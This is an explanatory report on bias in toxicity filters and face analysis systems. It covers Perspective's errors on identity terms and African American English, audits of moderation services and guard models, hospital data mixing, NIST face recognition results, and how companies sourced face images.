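The proportion of toxic comments may still have affected sensitivity to the training mix. Comments about sexual orientation and race were the most often toxic and the most sensitive. Across the Civil Comments groups, the correlation between sensitivity and the balance of toxic and harmless comments had a magnitude of 0.95, although the researchers found no such pattern in the medical images. The experiment divided the comments in only six ways, too few to separate this explanation from the latent separation hypothesis. The test set was also small for this purpose,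 since only about 3% of its 12,243 comments, or fewer than 400, would have mentioned sexual orientation.

### Data from another hospital

All these experiments took the extra examples from the same collection as the rest of the training data. In medicine, a developer who runs out of patient records usually has to get more from another hospital, and the new records can make a model worse.

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) treated four public collections of chest X-rays as four hospitals. They trained one model to recognise a disease using X-rays from one hospital and another using X-rays from two, then tested both models on patients from both hospitals. They measured accuracy separately for sick and healthy patients at each hospital, rather than for demographic groups, and looked at the worst of the four results.

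Adding the second hospital lowered this worst result in 47 of 108 combinations of hospitals and diagnoses, or 43%. This is surprising because half of the groups in the test came from the added hospital. When the researchers held the total number of X-rays constant, the share rose to 51%, so some of the benefit of a second hospital came from having more X-rays.

The researchers attribute the harm to the model learning to recognise the hospital. Pneumonia, for instance, appeared in 6.8% of the X-rays in one collection and 1.3% in another, so a model that can tell where an X-ray was taken can use this as a clue to the diagnosis. A network could distinguish one pair of hospitals from the other pair almost perfectly from a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. The clue is misleading for sick patients at the hospital where the disease is rare and for healthy patients at the hospital where it is common. In 37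 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy fell for these patients and rose for the others, as expected if the model relied on this clue.

The shortcut may not account for all of the harm. The models were often very poor at finding rare diseases, with a median worst-group accuracy of 16% for pneumonia. Adding many healthy patients can lower all of a model's scores, so more sick patients fall below a fixed threshold. A lower threshold might have recovered some of the loss.

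Compton and colleagues balanced the data by removing X-rays, mostly of healthy patients, until the disease was equally common in both hospitals' data. This improved the worst result in 45 of the 47 combinations where adding the second hospital had done harm, but the two-hospital model then beat the model trained on one hospital in only 33 of those. Balancing made the result worse in 26 of the 61 combinations where the second hospital had not done harm, probably because it discarded data.

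Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, describe the problem more generally. More examples reduce error, but examples from a different source can make the training data less like the cases the model will face. Suppose that, on some measure of how much two sets of data differ, a hospital's 1,000 records are at a distance of 0.1 from its future patients. It adds 3,000 records from elsewhere at a distance of 0.5. If distances simply average, the hospital now has four times as much data, but the distance has risen from 0.1 to 0.4. Whether the model improves depends on which effect is larger, and the researchers suggest measuring the distance on a small sample of a new source before adding the rest.

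In a follow-up, *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) found that even this test was unreliable for particular groups of patients. They trained models on 1,000 intensive-care patients from one of 12 American hospitals, then added 1,000 from another. For Black patients, the best choice of added hospital raised accuracy by an average of 4.2 percentage points, the worst lowered it by 4.1, and the median choice raised it by 0.6. Accuracy for a group did not reliably rise when the added hospital increased that group's share of the training data, or when the hospital's patients from that group were similar.

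Mismatched outcome rates were a better guide. Accuracy tended to improve when the added data brought a group's share of positive predictions closer to its true share of positive outcomes. This is partly arithmetic, since a model that predicts far too many or too few deaths must make mistakes. Comparing the two shares is still a useful check, and it resembles what Jigsaw did when it corrected the proportion of toxic comments for each word.

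Small samples weaken these findings. Each hospital's test set had 400 patients, and at one hospital only about 2% of patients were Black, which would be roughly eight people in the test set. In a second collection, Tan and colleagues report that adding emergency patients lowered accuracy for Black patients in urgent care by 4.2 points. That department had only 17 Black patients in total, so a single patient accounts for about 6 points of accuracy. This much noise could easily hide a real benefit from better representation.

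### Why the companies' results look better

The companies probably started from a much worse position. The learning curves suggest that a group's first examples usually help it most, and one case in the face recognition experiment resembles the gender classifiers. When Gwilliam and colleagues trained on Caucasian faces alone, the model was right on 66.5% of African pairs. Replacing a quarter of the Caucasian people with African people raised this to 74.8% and lowered accuracy on Caucasian faces by only half a point. Replacing another quarter raised accuracy on African pairs by only 1.6 points more. Balanced data may add little to a collection that already covers everyone reasonably well, but that is not evidence against adding darker-skinned women to a collection with hardly any.

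Most of the experiments also kept the size of the training set fixed, so every extra example from one group replaced an example from another. IBM, Microsoft and Jigsaw did not have to do this. Microsoft said it had expanded its data, and Jigsaw kept all its original comments. Fixed-size experiments are good for isolating the effect of the mix of groups, but they don't measure the benefit of having more data.

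The effect of the training mix also depends on how much of the model a developer retrains. For comments about sexual orientation, the mix made a difference of 9.4 points when training could change BERT's whole network and no difference when it could change only the final step. Alloula and colleagues also tested two large models that other developers had trained on more than a million images. Balancing chest X-rays by sex or race had little effect on these models, while balancing by the angle or type of X-ray gained about 3 points. A company that builds a classifier on top of a large existing model may therefore get less from new examples than IBM could in 2018, when it replaced its whole network.

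The task also matters. A gender classifier chooses between only two labels, and each labelled photograph of a darker-skinned woman is a direct example of the cases the audits found it getting wrong. Face recognition has to distinguish people who may look alike, including people who were never in the training data, and training on equal numbers of men and women did not make women's faces as easy to tell apart as men's. That result is no evidence that balanced data would fail for gender classification.

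Jigsaw could also choose its new examples individually, unlike a hospital that buys another hospital's records. A model trained on Jigsaw's added text could have learned only that encyclopedic prose is harmless, a shortcut like the one in the X-ray experiments, but the random control showed that this did not explain the narrower gaps. A company that adds photographs of darker-skinned women from a single new source faces the same risk. If nearly everyone in the new photographs is a woman, the classifier can learn to identify women by the camera or the background, and its errors will return when the photographs come from another source.

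## Later tests of deployed toxicity filters

Jigsaw added training text to correct Perspective's high toxicity scores for harmless sentences that name a group. From 2018 onwards, outside researchers tested the live product for this fault and for others the new text had not addressed, such as high scores for African American English.

### Harmless sentences that name a group

The original fault persisted. After Perspective was extended to French and German, the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch used it to score 198 phrases for *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"*. "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" received a toxicity score of 32%, compared with 3% when "French man" replaced "Black woman".

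Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, built a larger test of 3,728 short English texts. They chose what to test after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of 16 organisations that deal with online hate. Each harmless text closely resembles a hateful one, so a filter that reacts only to particular words will fail. In December 2020 they ran the texts through Perspective, using its "identity attack" score and a cut-off of 50%. These are the results for the harmless texts most relevant here:

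| Kind of harmless text | Example | Share Perspective got right |
|---|---|---|
| Swearing without hate | "I wish someone could get me the f*ck out of here." | 98.0% |
| Neutral mention of a group | "I live with two ___." | 84.1% |
| Praise for a group | "I love ___." | 54.0% |
| Slur reclaimed by the group it insults | (not reproduced) | 28.4% |
| Reply that refers to hate | "You have to stop calling ___ disgusting." | 18.4% |
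| Reply that quotes hate | "Statements like '___ are scum' are deeply hurtful." | 15.6% |
| Hateful statement negated | "No ___ deserves to die." | 3.8% |

Perspective did much better on neutral mentions than two research models trained on public Twitter data, which classified 20.6% and 58.7% of them correctly. This is consistent with Jigsaw's fix having helped, but the size of any improvement is unknown because Jigsaw had reported its progress in terms of the toxicity score and nobody ran these texts through the 2017 version. Perspective also treated almost half of the sentences praising a group as attacks on it.

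Perspective was almost equally accurate for all seven groups tested: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. On sentences that differed only in the group named, it was right between 79.6% and 80.8% of the time for each group. One of the research models was right on 34.9% of the sentences about women and 73.9% of those about gay people. The seven groups did not include white people or men, so these results don't show whether a sentence about either would have scored lower.

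### Reclaimed slurs and replies to hate

Perspective's errors on reclaimed slurs depended heavily on the word. It misclassified all 51 harmless sentences containing the N-word or one of two anti-gay slurs, but correctly classified 23 of the 30 containing "queer" or "bitch". It did well on swearing, so it could learn harmless uses of a rude word. Its training data probably contained far more friendly swearing than friendly uses of slurs.

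More training data might help with these sentences, because the text alone contains enough information to label them correctly. For every text in HateCheck, at least four of five human raters agreed with the intended label after seeing only the text. Röttger and colleagues think the models they tested would probably benefit from more examples of reclaimed slurs, negated hate and counterspeech (replies that oppose hate), but they warn that adding these examples could introduce new biases.

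Whether a comment is toxic can also depend on who is speaking. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, used Perspective to score tweets by prominent American drag queens. It rated a significant number of their accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Linguists call some of this language "mock impoliteness", meaning insults that LGBTQ people exchange to cope with hostility. The same words from a stranger could be abuse, but Perspective had no information about who was writing.

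A white nationalist can also write politely about deporting people. Perspective's stated purpose was to measure rudeness rather than hatred, which may explain part of the contrast. Drag queens are still harmed when a website removes their posts because of these scores.

### African American English

African American English (AAE) is a dialect used by many Black Americans and some other people. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that the toxicity filter Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6%, though AAE speakers understand both as harmless.

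Sap and colleagues looked for the source of such scores in two collections of tweets that researchers often use to train filters, one of about 25,000 tweets and the other of about 100,000. They used software to estimate each tweet's dialect from its words. In both collections, the more a tweet's wording resembled AAE, the more likely raters were to have marked it as offensive or abusive.

The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection. The first wrongly flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of the inoffensive tweets in white-aligned English. The second classifier's rates of wrongly flagging tweets as abusive were 26.0% and 4.5%. Comparing only overall accuracy would have made the first classifier seem to serve AAE speakers better, since it was 94.3% accurate on AAE and 87.5% accurate on white-aligned English. Its accuracy was probably higher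 on AAE because raters had marked most of the AAE tweets as offensive and the classifier usually gave those tweets the same label.

*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the same tendency in classifiers trained on five collections of tweets, so it does not come from one badly labelled dataset.

The evidence about Perspective is more mixed. When Sap's team scored tweets with it in December 2018, the correlation between toxicity and AAE was 0.31 in one of the two training collections and 0.45 in the other. Among 100,000 random tweets it was 0.06. The smaller training collection came from searches for hate-related terms, so its tweets were not typical. A correlation can also be small because few tweets in the sample are in AAE, even if those few score much too high. The finding that AAE tweets were up to twice as likely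 to be flagged applies to the classifiers the researchers trained, though some press coverage focused on Perspective.

### Why balancing identity terms cannot correct the raters

Jigsaw's method started from a list of words such as "gay" and "Muslim", none of which appear in "I saw his ass yesterday". Jigsaw could have added dialect words to the list and found that they were more common in comments labelled toxic. It would then have needed harmless comments in African American English (AAE) to add to the training data. If raters had labelled many of those harmless comments toxic, the model would have learned the raters' error from a larger sample.

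Jigsaw had mostly avoided this problem for identity terms by using Wikipedia articles, but Wikipedia's editors write in standard English, so the articles could not supply the missing dialect.

A more direct remedy is to give raters more context. Sap and colleagues had raters judge 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with five judgements per tweet in each. Raters saw the tweet alone, the tweet with its estimated dialect, or the tweet with its author's likely race. The table shows the share of AAE tweets that raters called offensive.

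| What raters saw | Offensive to somebody | Offensive to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All these reductions were statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. However, besides supplying a fact about the author, the instructions told raters that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, and gave examples that are harmless in AAE. Some raters may have followed this hint or wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. The researchers did not report training a classifier on the new labels, so the experiment shows that labels can change but not how much a filter would improve.

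Telling raters about dialect or race could also make some of them harsher. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, warns that this information can feed their biases. Raters also differ in ways that instructions don't remove. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black language were closer to the judgements of raters who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs than to those of other raters.

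*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that a model can link AAE with abuse even if every label is correct. This would happen if the training set contained many abusive AAE tweets and few harmless ones. Jigsaw found the same imbalance for the word "gay". A developer would then need to correct the labels first and the proportions second.

Jigsaw's chief operating officer, Dan Keyserling, told Fortune in 2019 that the company was working with the researchers to improve its technology. Fortune reported that he did not say where Jigsaw's raters came from or whether the company would give them information about authors' race.

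### The same sentence in three languages

AlgorithmWatch also tested German, French and English versions of a comment that ends "This is my story, as a gay man". The German version scored 71%, the English 30% and the French 5%. A website that deletes comments scoring above 70% would remove the German version and publish the other two. AlgorithmWatch suggested that Jigsaw had used different training data for each language, so correcting the English data would not necessarily help German speakers.

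Part of the German score may have come from the language rather than the word for "gay". The 2026 paper by Hartmann and colleagues on Perspective's closure cites research in which German text generally scored higher than comparable text in other languages. A higher threshold for German could correct for that. But AlgorithmWatch also found the largest score differences between identity words in German, and a single threshold cannot remove those differences.

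In Hindi, the filter made the opposite error and scored abuse too low. The same paper cites a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. The filter would have given Hindi speakers much less protection from insults like this one.

### An audit of five services

In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues compared Perspective with moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They sent the services about five million queries between March and August 2024, using four collections of text that were each half harmful and half harmless. The table shows two of them. Civil Comments contains real comments, many with explicit abuse. ToxiGen contains mostly machine-written statements, and the hateful ones usually avoid slurs. For example, one links a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin.

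| Service | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | Civil Comments: harmful missed | ToxiGen: harmless flagged | ToxiGen: harmful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |

OpenAI's 33.2% does not fit its published accuracy of 70.3% on ToxiGen. If half of the texts were harmful, that accuracy would mean the filter missed about 54% of the harmful ones.

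Perspective flagged harmless text less often than the other filters in both Civil Comments and ToxiGen, but it missed three quarters of the hateful statements in ToxiGen. This is partly due to its threshold. Its AUC on ToxiGen was 0.83, so it usually scored a hateful statement above a harmless one, and a lower threshold would have caught more of the hate. Its results on Civil Comments may overstate its performance, because Jigsaw published that collection and could have used it in training. In HateXplain, a collection of short posts, Perspective flagged 42.3% of the harmless ones.

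The auditors also replaced words for minorities with words for the corresponding majority and compared the scores. All five services tended to give higher scores to sentences that named LGBTQIA+ people. The word "gay" had the largest effect, an average difference of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences containing the minority words carried a hate label. A filter trained on such data without correcting the proportions would reproduce the fault that Jigsaw had described years earlier.

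Perspective seems to have wrongly flagged neutral mentions of groups less often than its competitors. Two of the researchers sorted a sample of the services' errors by hand, including 928 false positives. Neutral mentions of a group made up 6% of Perspective's false positives, compared with 15% of OpenAI's, 18% of Google's, 20% of Amazon's and 27% of Microsoft's. A service can have a low share simply because it makes many false positives of other kinds, but Perspective also had the lowest false positive rate on ToxiGen, where many harmless sentences name a group. Slurs that were not hateful in context made up 23% of Perspective's false positives, the highest share among the five services.

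The services differed enough to matter to anyone choosing one. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people. Since 200 of those statements were harmless, it must have flagged at least 185 harmless ones.

### Language models as moderators

Companies increasingly use language models to screen text. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested three "guard" models, which developers normally use to check what people ask a chatbot. Two of the three authors work for Tuteliq, a company that builds moderation systems.

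Their English test used 973 of HateCheck's harmless texts and its 140 examples of implicit hate, meaning hate without slurs or swearing. Röttger's published results cover the same texts, which makes it possible to work out Perspective's error rates for comparison:

| System | Harmless texts flagged | Implicit hate missed |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, December 2020 | 58% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, small version | 41.3% | 15.0% |
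| Qwen3Guard, larger version | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% |

The larger Qwen3Guard made about half as many errors of each kind as Perspective had. PolyGuard missed almost no hate but flagged slightly more harmless text. HateCheck has been public for years, so the developers of newer models may have trained on it. But the guard models were not designed for this task, which may have lowered their scores.

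These totals combine mentions of groups with counterspeech, reclaimed slurs and other harmless texts, so they do not show how often an identity word alone causes a guard model to flag a text. More direct evidence comes from 2024 tests of OpenAI's moderation service, which screens text for ChatGPT. Hartmann and colleagues found that "gay" and "muslim" were among the words that contributed most to the service's false positives on ToxiGen. The old fault therefore recurred in at least one newer service, but it is unclear how common it is in current language models.

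Larger models helped some languages more than others. The larger Qwen3Guard missed 63% of the implicit hate in Arabic and 77% in Hindi written with Latin letters. PolyGuard missed only 16% and 40%, but it flagged more than half of the harmless texts in each language. Sabadin and colleagues found that all three guard models were barely better than chance at scoring implicit hate above harmless texts in these two languages.

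### Why outsiders cannot explain Perspective's errors

If Perspective scores harmless AAE comments too high, the raters may have misunderstood the dialect, the instructions may have told them to mark swearing as toxic, or the training data may have contained too few harmless AAE comments. Each cause needs a different remedy. Jigsaw did not document who its raters were, where all the comments came from or how it had them labelled, so outsiders can measure the error but can't tell which of these causes produced it.

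Under Jigsaw's published definition, a toxic comment must be both rude and likely to drive people away. According to the 2026 paper by Hartmann and colleagues, however, the instructions let raters mark a comment as toxic if it met either condition. Raters could therefore label a comment toxic for rudeness alone. Friendly swearing in AAE might be an example of such a comment.

Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without always telling its users. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues measured the effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). They used RealToxicityPrompts, about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to test whether language models continue them with toxic text. Its creators had scored the openings with Perspective by September 2020. When Pozzobon's team rescored them in February 2023, about 10,000 had changed from toxic to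 non-toxic and only 232 had changed the other way.

The researchers describe this as a net fall of 49% in toxic openings, but their table shows a fall from 21,744 to 11,676, which is 46%. The newer version may have produced fewer false positives or missed more abuse, and the counts alone can't show which.

Retraining the filter also changed comparisons between language models. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark that was then about six months old. The toxicity results changed for 13 models, and 24 models moved in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd, although its output was the same.

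Nobody outside the company can retest the model versions that produced the AAE scores from 2018 and the HateCheck scores from 2020. If researchers later found a smaller gap, they could not tell whether Jigsaw had added data, changed the raters' instructions or replaced the model.

### From comment filter to training data for language models

Perspective's errors could affect more than the people whose comments it scored, because developers also used it to clean training text for language models. Hartmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and found that 29 used it for this purpose. They name Google and DeepMind among the companies that reported doing so.

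Suppose a developer removes every web page with a toxicity score above some threshold, and this removes 2% of harmless pages in standard English but 10% of harmless pages in AAE. The language model's training data then contains a smaller share of AAE than the web did, and the remaining AAE is the kind least like ordinary swearing and banter. The paper cites earlier research on filtering to argue that such models become worse at understanding and producing the language of the affected groups.

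Many developers then used Perspective to evaluate the finished models, and 61 of the papers used it this way. A model could get a better toxicity score by avoiding AAE or the word "gay". The evaluation would not show what the filter had wrongly removed, because Perspective would score the same text as toxic. This chain of effects is plausible, and experiments support parts of it, but the paper acknowledges that its account of the whole loop rests on qualitative evidence and a review of publications. Nobody has measured how much of any current model's behaviour comes from Perspective.

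### The end of the service

Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw says it is ending the service because AI has become more capable and "there is now less demand for a standalone tool specific to this area". It is not offering direct help with moving to another service.

The closure will also end outside testing of Perspective. To preserve some of the evidence, Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. They have also asked Jigsaw to publish the models for each language and the instructions it gave raters. Researchers will be able to use the saved scores to compare new filters with Perspective's last version, but without the models they won't be able to score new sentences or repeat the tests of earlier versions.

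Hartmann and colleagues, who criticize Perspective themselves, write that the amount of criticism is not evidence that Perspective was worse than competing services whose makers disclosed less. Outsiders know unusually much about what went wrong with Perspective because Jigsaw published descriptions of its models, some of its training data and its own tests for bias.

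## Later tests of face analysis, and the products withdrawn

IBM left the face recognition market in June 2020, and Microsoft announced that it would retire gender classification in 2023. Outsiders therefore had only a few years to check whether the improvements of 2018 had lasted and whether they extended to other people, photographs and tasks.

### Gender classifiers on mugshots

The largest check was the mugshot test by Qiu and colleagues, which covered 127,319 photographs. These were the error rates for all four groups:

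| | African American women | African American men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 3.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 1.9% | 2.1% | 0.5% |

Microsoft's gap of 3.5 percentage points is small compared with the 20.8 points that the first audit measured on parliamentary portraits. But its product still mislabeled photographs of African American women at about 18 times the rate for photographs of white men.

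Many of the remaining errors seem to depend on the picture as well as the person. The collection has several mugshots of most people, and Microsoft's product mislabelled only 30 of the 5,929 African American women in every picture of them. So most of its 930 errors were probably on women it labelled correctly in another photograph. Qiu's team suggests that unusual hair length and poor exposure may have caused some of the mistakes.

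On the parliamentary portraits, Microsoft's error rate was now highest for darker-skinned men, at 6.6%, compared with 4.1% for darker-skinned women. The second audit had found fewer errors on darker-skinned men. The difference may come from how errors were counted. Qiu's team counted mugshots for which Microsoft's product gave no answer as errors, and may have done the same with the portraits, while the second audit left such photographs out.

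### People with Down syndrome

The audits had sorted people by gender and skin type, so a company could do well on them and still serve other groups badly. In *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome*, Rondina, Vinci and colleagues (2025) tested Amazon's and Clarifai's products on 200 pictures of people with Down syndrome and 200 of people without it. The paper comes from a 2023 conference, so the versions tested date from that year or earlier.

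Amazon's and Clarifai's products each correctly labelled 85 of the 100 boys and men with Down syndrome. In the comparison group, Amazon's correctly labelled 94 of the 100 boys and men, and Clarifai's 97. Amazon's made no mistakes on the girls and women with Down syndrome.

Age may explain part of the difference. All the males with Down syndrome whom the products mislabelled were children or adolescents, and boys may be harder to classify whether or not they have the condition. The comparison pictures showed people aged about 3 to 85, while the researchers knew the ages of only 130 of the people with Down syndrome. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy to the products' training data, but they could not inspect that data or retrain either product.

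Amazon advises customers to use only answers with at least 99% confidence. In the study, its product gave a correct answer at that level for 90% of the males in the comparison group but only 66% of the males with Down syndrome. The others got a wrong answer or one below 99% confidence.

### Computer-generated faces

Accuracy was much lower in a test on AI-generated faces. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated 26,400 faces with two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Their prompts asked for a front photo of an Asian, Black or White man or woman, usually with an adjective such as "happy" or "unhappy". They cropped the pictures to the face and ran them through three widely used gender classifiers: InsightFace, DeepFace and FairFace. The table shows how often each classifier was right on faces from the newer generator.

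| Prompt | InsightFace | DeepFace | FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, no adjective | 89.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Women, no adjective | 83.0% | 76.5% | 99.8% |
| Black women, no adjective | 58.5% | 58.5% | at least 95.5% |
| "Unhappy" women | 12.3% | 9.7% | at least 88.7% |

For "unhappy" Black women, InsightFace was right on 1.0% of the pictures, or 2 out of 200.

"Right" here means that the classifier agreed with the prompt. The newer generator drew "unhappy" women as older and less groomed, without make-up, and some of the faces may not look like women. But FairFace agreed with the prompt for at least 88.7% of the "unhappy" women. Even if all its mistakes were on Black women, it was right on at least 66% of them. Most of the pictures of "unhappy" Black women therefore contained enough information for a classifier to give the expected answer, yet InsightFace got nearly all of them wrong. The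 missing make-up may be one reason, since IBM's researchers had found that gender classifiers treat make-up as a sign of a female face.

FairFace's developers balanced its training data by race, gender and age, so its results fit the idea that better data narrows gaps. But the three classifiers also differ in other ways, and nobody trained the same network on each collection. The test also didn't cover any of the products in the 2018 audits. It does suggest that developers can still obtain a gender classifier with gaps at least as large as those of 2017.

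### Face recognition in 2019

Qiu's team also checked whether photographs with the wrong gender label caused more face recognition errors. When one of two pictures of different people had the wrong label, the software was less likely to wrongly match them. But it was worse at matching photographs of the same person when some had the right gender label and others the wrong one.

In 2019, NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. When the algorithms compared two photographs, false matches were 10 to 100 times as frequent for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

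The pattern reversed for some algorithms developed in China, which had low false match rates for East Asian faces. According to NIST slides from 2022, some Chinese algorithms made more false matches on Europeans. This suggests that the gaps don't arise only because some groups' faces are harder to tell apart. Chinese developers probably had more East Asian faces to train on, though NIST did not know what data any developer had used. The experiment by Gwilliam and colleagues is consistent with this explanation, since their model trained only on Asian faces did best on Asian pairs, though it did poorly on every group.

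The technology policy think tank ITIF disputed negative readings of the 2019 results in *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020). It pointed out that anyone could submit an algorithm to NIST, including small research groups with nothing on the market. It also noted that some highly accurate algorithms had "undetectable" gaps in false positives when they searched a database for a face. This shows that large gaps are avoidable, but not that accurate algorithms in general are free of them.

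### Face recognition now

By 2022 the gaps had shrunk, though it was hard to say by how much, according to Biometric Update's *FRVT follow-up on demographic differentials shows progress*. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes the leading algorithms as very accurate but says that their error rates still generally differ between groups. False matches are more common for Asian and African faces, for women, and for the old and the very young, with some exceptions.

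In *Face Recognition*, a talk in June 2026, the NIST scientist Grother (2026) showed more recent results for one algorithm, made by the Slovak company Innovatrics. Among men aged 20 to 35, with the same threshold for everybody, it falsely matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs of Polish men, 1 in 1,600 pairs of Vietnamese men and 1 in 1,550 pairs of Ghanaian men. Its rates for women could be much higher, and NIST gives about 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65.

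Even very low false match rates matter when software compares one face with everyone in a database. In an example from NIST, a database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The software falsely matches 1 in 100,000 pairs of women and 1 in 10 million pairs of men, and never matches a woman with a man. A woman who is not in the database has about a 20% chance of matching someone who is (20,000 ÷ 100,000). For a man the chance is 0.8% (80,000 ÷ 10,000,000), even though the database holds four times as many men as women.

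NIST also runs such searches on a real database of about 350,000 people from four regions. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that 2 in 1,000 searches for Eastern European women who are not in the database return a false match. For one algorithm, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high, or roughly 40% of searches. Part of this difference arises because the database contains more East Asian women (94,115) than Eastern European women (27,994). NIST corrects for this by dividing each group's rate by the number of people from that group, which reduces the factor to about 60. For another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times the rate for Eastern European women, even before this correction.

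### What NIST says about the causes

NIST gives two reasons why false match rates differ between groups even with good photographs: developers do not train their algorithms on diverse data, and they do not train them to equalize those rates. If the second reason is right, adding photographs alone may leave part of the gap. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page that summarizes its results, makes the weaker claim that under-representation in the training data "can" cause these gaps. Both statements are expert judgements rather than experimental results, because NIST tests finished algorithms without seeing how developers trained them.

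Face recognition software often misses a match because the picture is poor. The camera may underexpose dark skin, or nobody may have adjusted it for very tall or short people. Better lighting or a better camera position would help in these cases without new training data.

Some developers have reduced their gaps since 2019, but NIST doesn't say how. They may have used more diverse data or changed how their software searches. NIST found that some database search algorithms keep their false alarm rates stable, for instance by adjusting similarity scores according to the other faces in the database.

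NIST advises customers to set the match threshold for whichever group has the most false matches. This reduces false matches in that group, but the software will miss more true matches for everyone.

### Why IBM and Microsoft withdrew their products

IBM stopped offering face recognition and face analysis software during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd. The same month, Amazon suspended police use of its face recognition product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell its own to the police until a federal law regulated the technology. The Algorithmic Justice League links these decisions to the killing and to growing opposition to surveillance that uses faces and other biometric data. More accurate gender labels would not have addressed that opposition, and more accurate face recognition might have made the surveillance more effective.

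In a later statement on face analysis, quoted by the League, Microsoft said it would not support a general-purpose system that "purports to infer emotional states, gender, age" and other attributes. The word "purports" suggests doubt about whether software should make such inferences from a face at all, a question that more training data cannot settle.

The companies' test results don't explain the withdrawals either, since IBM gave up gender classification when its gap was still large, and Microsoft did so when its gap was fairly small.

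Withdrawing a classifier ends its errors for every group, along with any benefit from its correct answers. Customers who still want gender labels can switch to another product. Amazon's did reasonably well on the parliamentary portraits, but customers who switched to a program like InsightFace may have gotten much worse results for Black women. Nobody seems to have published figures on which products customers chose.

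### What outsiders can still test

The withdrawals limited which products Rondina and colleagues could test in their study of Down syndrome. They could not use IBM's because the company had discontinued it, or Microsoft's because it no longer returned a gender. They left out Face++ because it charged for tests and kept the images indefinitely. As a result, their study covers none of the three products that improved between the 2017 and 2018 audits. It is unknown whether those improvements helped people with Down syndrome, and outsiders can no longer test IBM's or Microsoft's products to find out.

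The Algorithmic Justice League's 2023 release for the fifth anniversary of *Gender Shades* added no new measurements to the responses from the first audit. The published evidence on IBM's improved version comes mainly from the second audit and from experiments by IBM's own researchers, both of which used portraits of members of parliament. Microsoft's improved version has also been tested on photos of celebrities and on mugshots.

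NIST's current face analysis tests include age estimation but not gender classification, so customers who buy a gender classifier today have to rely on the seller's figures, occasional academic studies or their own tests.

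## How companies obtained the faces they added

IBM and Microsoft retrained their gender classifiers in 2018 but did not publish whose photographs they used or how they obtained them. More is known about two later collections, IBM's Diversity in Faces and Google's face scans for the Pixel 4 phone. Journalists investigated both, and IBM's collection led to lawsuits in which people who had downloaded it testified about what they did with it.

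Jigsaw could correct its toxicity filter with sentences from Wikipedia articles, but a company that lacks photographs of darker-skinned women has to get them from the women themselves or from someone who has photographed them.

### IBM's million faces from Flickr

In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of measurements and descriptions of about a million faces, which it offered free to researchers who wanted to make face analysis fairer. The pictures came from a collection of about 100 million photographs that Yahoo had published in 2014. Users had uploaded them over the previous ten years to Flickr, a photo-sharing website that Yahoo owned.

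Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019) describe in *Diversity in Faces* how they chose the million pictures. They downloaded a picture only if it had a Creative Commons licence, which lets other people reuse a work without paying. Software then found the faces, and the researchers discarded blurred or black-and-white pictures, and faces that were very small or turned away from the camera. They did not select people by skin colour, age or sex, so the collection had roughly the same mix of people as Flickr. They acknowledge that it was "not completely balanced".

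The collection was meant to help researchers measure how diverse a set of faces is. For each face, software calculated distances and proportions, such as the width of the nose relative to its height, as well as symmetry, contrast and skin colour. It measured skin colour with this formula, in which *L* is the lightness of the skin in the photograph, from 0 to 100, and *b* is its yellowness:

Individual typology angle = arctan((*L* − 50) ÷ *b*) × 180 ÷ π

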